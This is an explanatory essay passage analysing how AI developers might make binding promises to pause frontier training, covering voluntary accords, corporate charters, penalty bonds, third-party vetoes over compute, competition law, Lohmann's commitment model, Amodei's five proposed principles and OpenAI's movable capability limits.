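### An accord that nobody can enforce

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 took on less risk than they would under any of these laws. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and nobody can sue a signatory for ignoring it. A president could still punish a company, for instance by cancelling its government contracts, but whether he did would depend on his interests at the time.

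The accord could still have some effect. A company that has publicly agreed to something finds it harder to argue later that a law requiring the same thing is unworkable. A signatory could also copy the accord's controls into its SB 53 framework, which would make them enforceable in California. If a signatory falsely told customers that it followed the accord, a state could sue it for deception. None of this would bind a company to stop training, because the accord contains no promise to do so.

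### Boards, deposits and second keys

A company can also bind itself privately. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring combined private and public control. California's attorney general approved it under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. It has not needed to show that it would use this power against the managers' wishes.

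A board's legal power to stop a chief executive may have little effect if staff and investors side with him, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. It dismissed Sam Altman in a dispute that was not about a training run. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

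Anthropic could write a promise to pause into its corporate charter, which is harder to change than a policy because shareholders must vote on any change. However, its founders hold just over half the votes on most matters, so they could probably remove the promise. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, which excludes members of the public who relied on the promise.

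A contract with a penalty gives somebody a financial reason to notice a breach. Enel, an Italian power company, sold bonds that paid an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest if it missed an emissions target. It missed the target for 2023 and paid. An AI developer could sell similar bonds that paid more interest if it restarted training early. On $10 billion of bonds, an extra quarter of a point is $25 million a year, the cost of two and a half days of delay in the earlier example. The penalty would have to be far larger than Enel's to matter.

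American judges usually refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the loss it is supposed to cover, and it is hard to estimate what a customer loses when a developer resumes too soon. A developer might avoid this problem by placing money with a trustee, who would return it at the end of the pause or give it to a charity if the developer restarted early. This would work like the bet made by Schelling's buyer.

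A third party could be given the power to block a training run, which avoids the need to calculate a penalty. For example, a developer that rents its chips could sign a contract under which the supplier releases capacity for a new pretraining run only after a named assessor agrees in writing. This would restrict training directly and take effect before any harm occurs. However, the developer could still buy chips elsewhere or persuade the supplier to drop the clause. The supplier would lose rent by enforcing it, and may also be an investor in the developer, as Google and Amazon are in Anthropic. The arrangement would be stronger if the assessor had to agree to any change in the contract.

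### The law against stopping together

Competition law makes a joint promise harder to make. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union's founding treaty lists agreements to limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement among AI companies not to train stronger models before March would also limit technical development, though its purpose would be safety.

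Safety is a weaker defence in American antitrust law than one might expect. An American engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public. Even a developer that only offers publicly to stop if its rivals do may run some legal risk, since American regulators have acted against companies that publicly invited competitors to raise prices together.

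This obstacle is easy to exaggerate. A company can decide on its own to stop, and competitors can lobby together for a law that stops them all. They can ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a plan in advance, and Congress can exempt them. Courts are also more lenient towards shared technical standards than towards agreements on output. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Recommending which tests a developer should pass before a run would be legally safer for that body than agreeing on the date of the run. But the three companies could write standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, which competition law exists to prevent.

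| Device | Who could enforce it? | What would a breach cost? | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Only if the company's framework does |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York State | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Only if the company's framework does |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up to 3% of revenue, or withdrawal from the market | Mainly for models that reach the European market |
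| Consumer-protection law | State attorneys general | Fines, lost profits, court orders | Yes, if statements about it mislead |
| Securities law | SEC, investors who lost money | Fines and damages | Only what investors hear about it |
| White House accord | Nobody | Goodwill | It contains no promise to stop |
| Charter or board | Directors, large shareholders | Depends on the directors | It can |
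| Bond or deposit | Bondholders, trustee | Whatever the contract sets | It can |
| Assessor's veto over chips | Assessor and supplier | The run can't start on those chips | Yes |

### How much room should a promise leave?

A promise to stop can be too hard to break. Suppose a developer has paused all training when attackers begin shutting down hospitals, and only a stronger model could find the security flaws in time to fix them. Almost everyone would want the developer to resume training, but a promise that allowed no exceptions would prevent it.

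*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, by the economist Susanne Lohmann (1992), shows how to combine a firm promise with an exit. It starts from the problem of surprise inflation that Kydland and Prescott had described. A government can make low inflation believable by handing decisions to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but in a deep recession that banker will do too little to save jobs. In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty that everybody knows beforehand. The best penalty is above zero but finite, because with none the government would overrule the banker constantly and nobody would believe in low inflation, while an unlimited one would let the banker's excessive caution do great harm in a crisis.

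An example with invented numbers shows how this would work for a developer. In nine half-years out of ten, the developer faces ordinary commercial pressure, and restarting would earn it 10 but harm others by 30, a net loss of 20. In the tenth, a large shock makes restarting worth 100 to the developer and harmless to others. If the developer breaks its promise, it forfeits a deposit to charity, so the money isn't lost to society.

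| Deposit | Under ordinary pressure | In a large shock | Average gain to society per half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restarts | Restarts | 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8 |
| 40 | Stays stopped | Restarts | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Unlimited | Stays stopped | Stays stopped | 0 |

Any deposit between 10 and 100 gives the best result. People can rely on the promise in ordinary times, and they know in advance roughly what would end it.

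In Lohmann's model, the government never has to overrule the banker, because the banker sees when a shock is large enough to make overruling worthwhile and changes policy just enough to prevent it. An outside assessor could do the same. If the developer would lose 100 by staying stopped and 40 by overruling the assessor, the assessor might approve a smaller, closely watched run worth 61 to the developer. The developer would then lose only 39 by staying within those limits, which is less than it would lose by overruling the assessor. The public would keep most of the protection, even in an emergency.

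One way AI developers differ from Lohmann's government is that their temptation to break the promise may grow, which makes the deposit harder to set. If ordinary pressure doubles every half-year, it rises from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80, so a deposit of 40 is too small by the fourth half-year. A deposit tied to the company's value would remain effective longer than a fixed sum.

The other difference is that Lohmann's government wants what the public wants, so a shock big enough to make it accept the penalty is usually a real emergency. A developer might also pay 40 because a rival's launch threatens to cost it 60, which isn't an emergency for anyone else. A fixed penalty of 40 would allow a restart in both cases. The penalty could instead be 20 if an independent assessor confirmed a public emergency and 200 otherwise. The developer would then restart in the large shock but not because of the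 rival. This arrangement depends heavily on the assessor, who must be quick, competent and hard to pressure.

### Amodei's five principles

The federal law that Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a more general limit on the pace of frontier development. It would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial release, so it would cover activities that SB 53 leaves mostly to the company.

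For the speed limit, Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. Safety and security work would be exempt. By the formula applied earlier to Anthropic's 14-day wait, a developer would lose 20 to 30 days per model if the new model made research one and a half times as fast, and 45 to 68 days if it made research four times as fast.

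A developer could avoid the wait by dividing progress into small steps. Ten updates that each improve a model by 3 per cent improve it by 34 per cent in total, but each update might be too small to count as significantly greater. Lifland finds the delay too short even if the wait applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. An agency could prevent this avoidance by comparing each new model with the last one to complete its wait, so that small improvements count together.

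In Amodei's outline, the agency could lengthen the wait substantially. That protects the rule against pressure from companies, but Lohmann's argument suggests that officials should also be able to shorten the wait in a crisis, as long as they face some penalty for doing so. New Zealand did something similar in 1989, when it let the government impose a different aim on the central bank for up to a year, but only by public order. A law on AI could let a minister or agency head suspend the wait for one named model and a fixed time, with published reasons. Officials could then respond to an attack on hospitals, but would find it embarrassing to claim such an emergency whenever a developer fell behind.

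UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes two methods Amodei considers for the fifth principle. The law could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or use models above certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers thresholds, which an agency would set, while Lifland prefers limits on computing power. Thresholds follow the danger more closely, but somebody has to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and could come under pressure with billions of dollars at stake. A limit on computing power needs less judgement, though it would restrain careful and careless companies equally.

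Some critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company writes rules that keep out its rivals. They point to the draft bill it promoted in October, which would have overridden some state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while this debate is public and most people distrust the industry. Parts of Amodei's November essay also go against the company's interest. He writes that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Mowshowitz quotes him, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. States could then keep stricter rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Whether Anthropic lobbies for a bill with those terms will be better evidence than the essay.

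Others fear that officials would block models arbitrarily or for political ends. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent this. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of the science. He still supports giving officials the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own gains.

Representative Greg Casar objects that slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would write a promise to stop into law, making it much harder to abandon than a company's policy. But a later Congress could still repeal it, and would be tempted to if another country seemed close to building such a system.

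Any law has the same weakness to some degree, because governments change their plans too. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo because both houses of Congress have to vote, but it is also harder to pass. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the White House may not welcome their bills, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

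### OpenAI's movable limits

OpenAI's proposal of the same day calls for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. It would also require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

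A company that promises not to pass a limit until it can do X is easier to believe than one that promises never to pass it, and it has an incentive to work on X. If X is a test that outsiders can repeat, the company can raise the limit after passing it without breaking its promise.

OpenAI has not yet defined X. It wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing. It suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. But UA.News, citing Pachocki, notes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. The same score might therefore mean different things at two companies. Perplexity also mainly reflects pretraining. A developer could make a model much more capable through RL training without a matching improvement in the score,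 so the thresholds would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations.

The condition about human capabilities could by itself weaken the limit. If the limit is twice what a skilled person can do, and AI tools raise that person's score from 100 to 150, the limit rises from 200 to 300 even though the models are no safer. OpenAI could prevent this by measuring people without AI tools, or by also requiring progress on safety before the limit rises.

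OpenAI argues that laboratories alone should not decide how far superintelligence may exceed people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). It concedes that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". But according to UA.News, it does not explain what role government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In Lohmann's terms, the limit can be changed but there is no known penalty for changing it, so a company under ordinary commercial pressure could raise it as easily as one facing an emergency.

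The best reply is that this is a first outline. NDTV Profit reports that Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI has also decided to publish its perplexity scores over time, which gives competitors useful information and lets outsiders see how quickly it is approaching any threshold based on them. It could do more without waiting for Congress or its rivals. It could write the first threshold into its SB 53 framework, name the test it must meet before crossing that threshold, and promise 90 days' notice before changing either. California could then sue if OpenAI crossed the threshold without meeting the test or changed the rule without notice.
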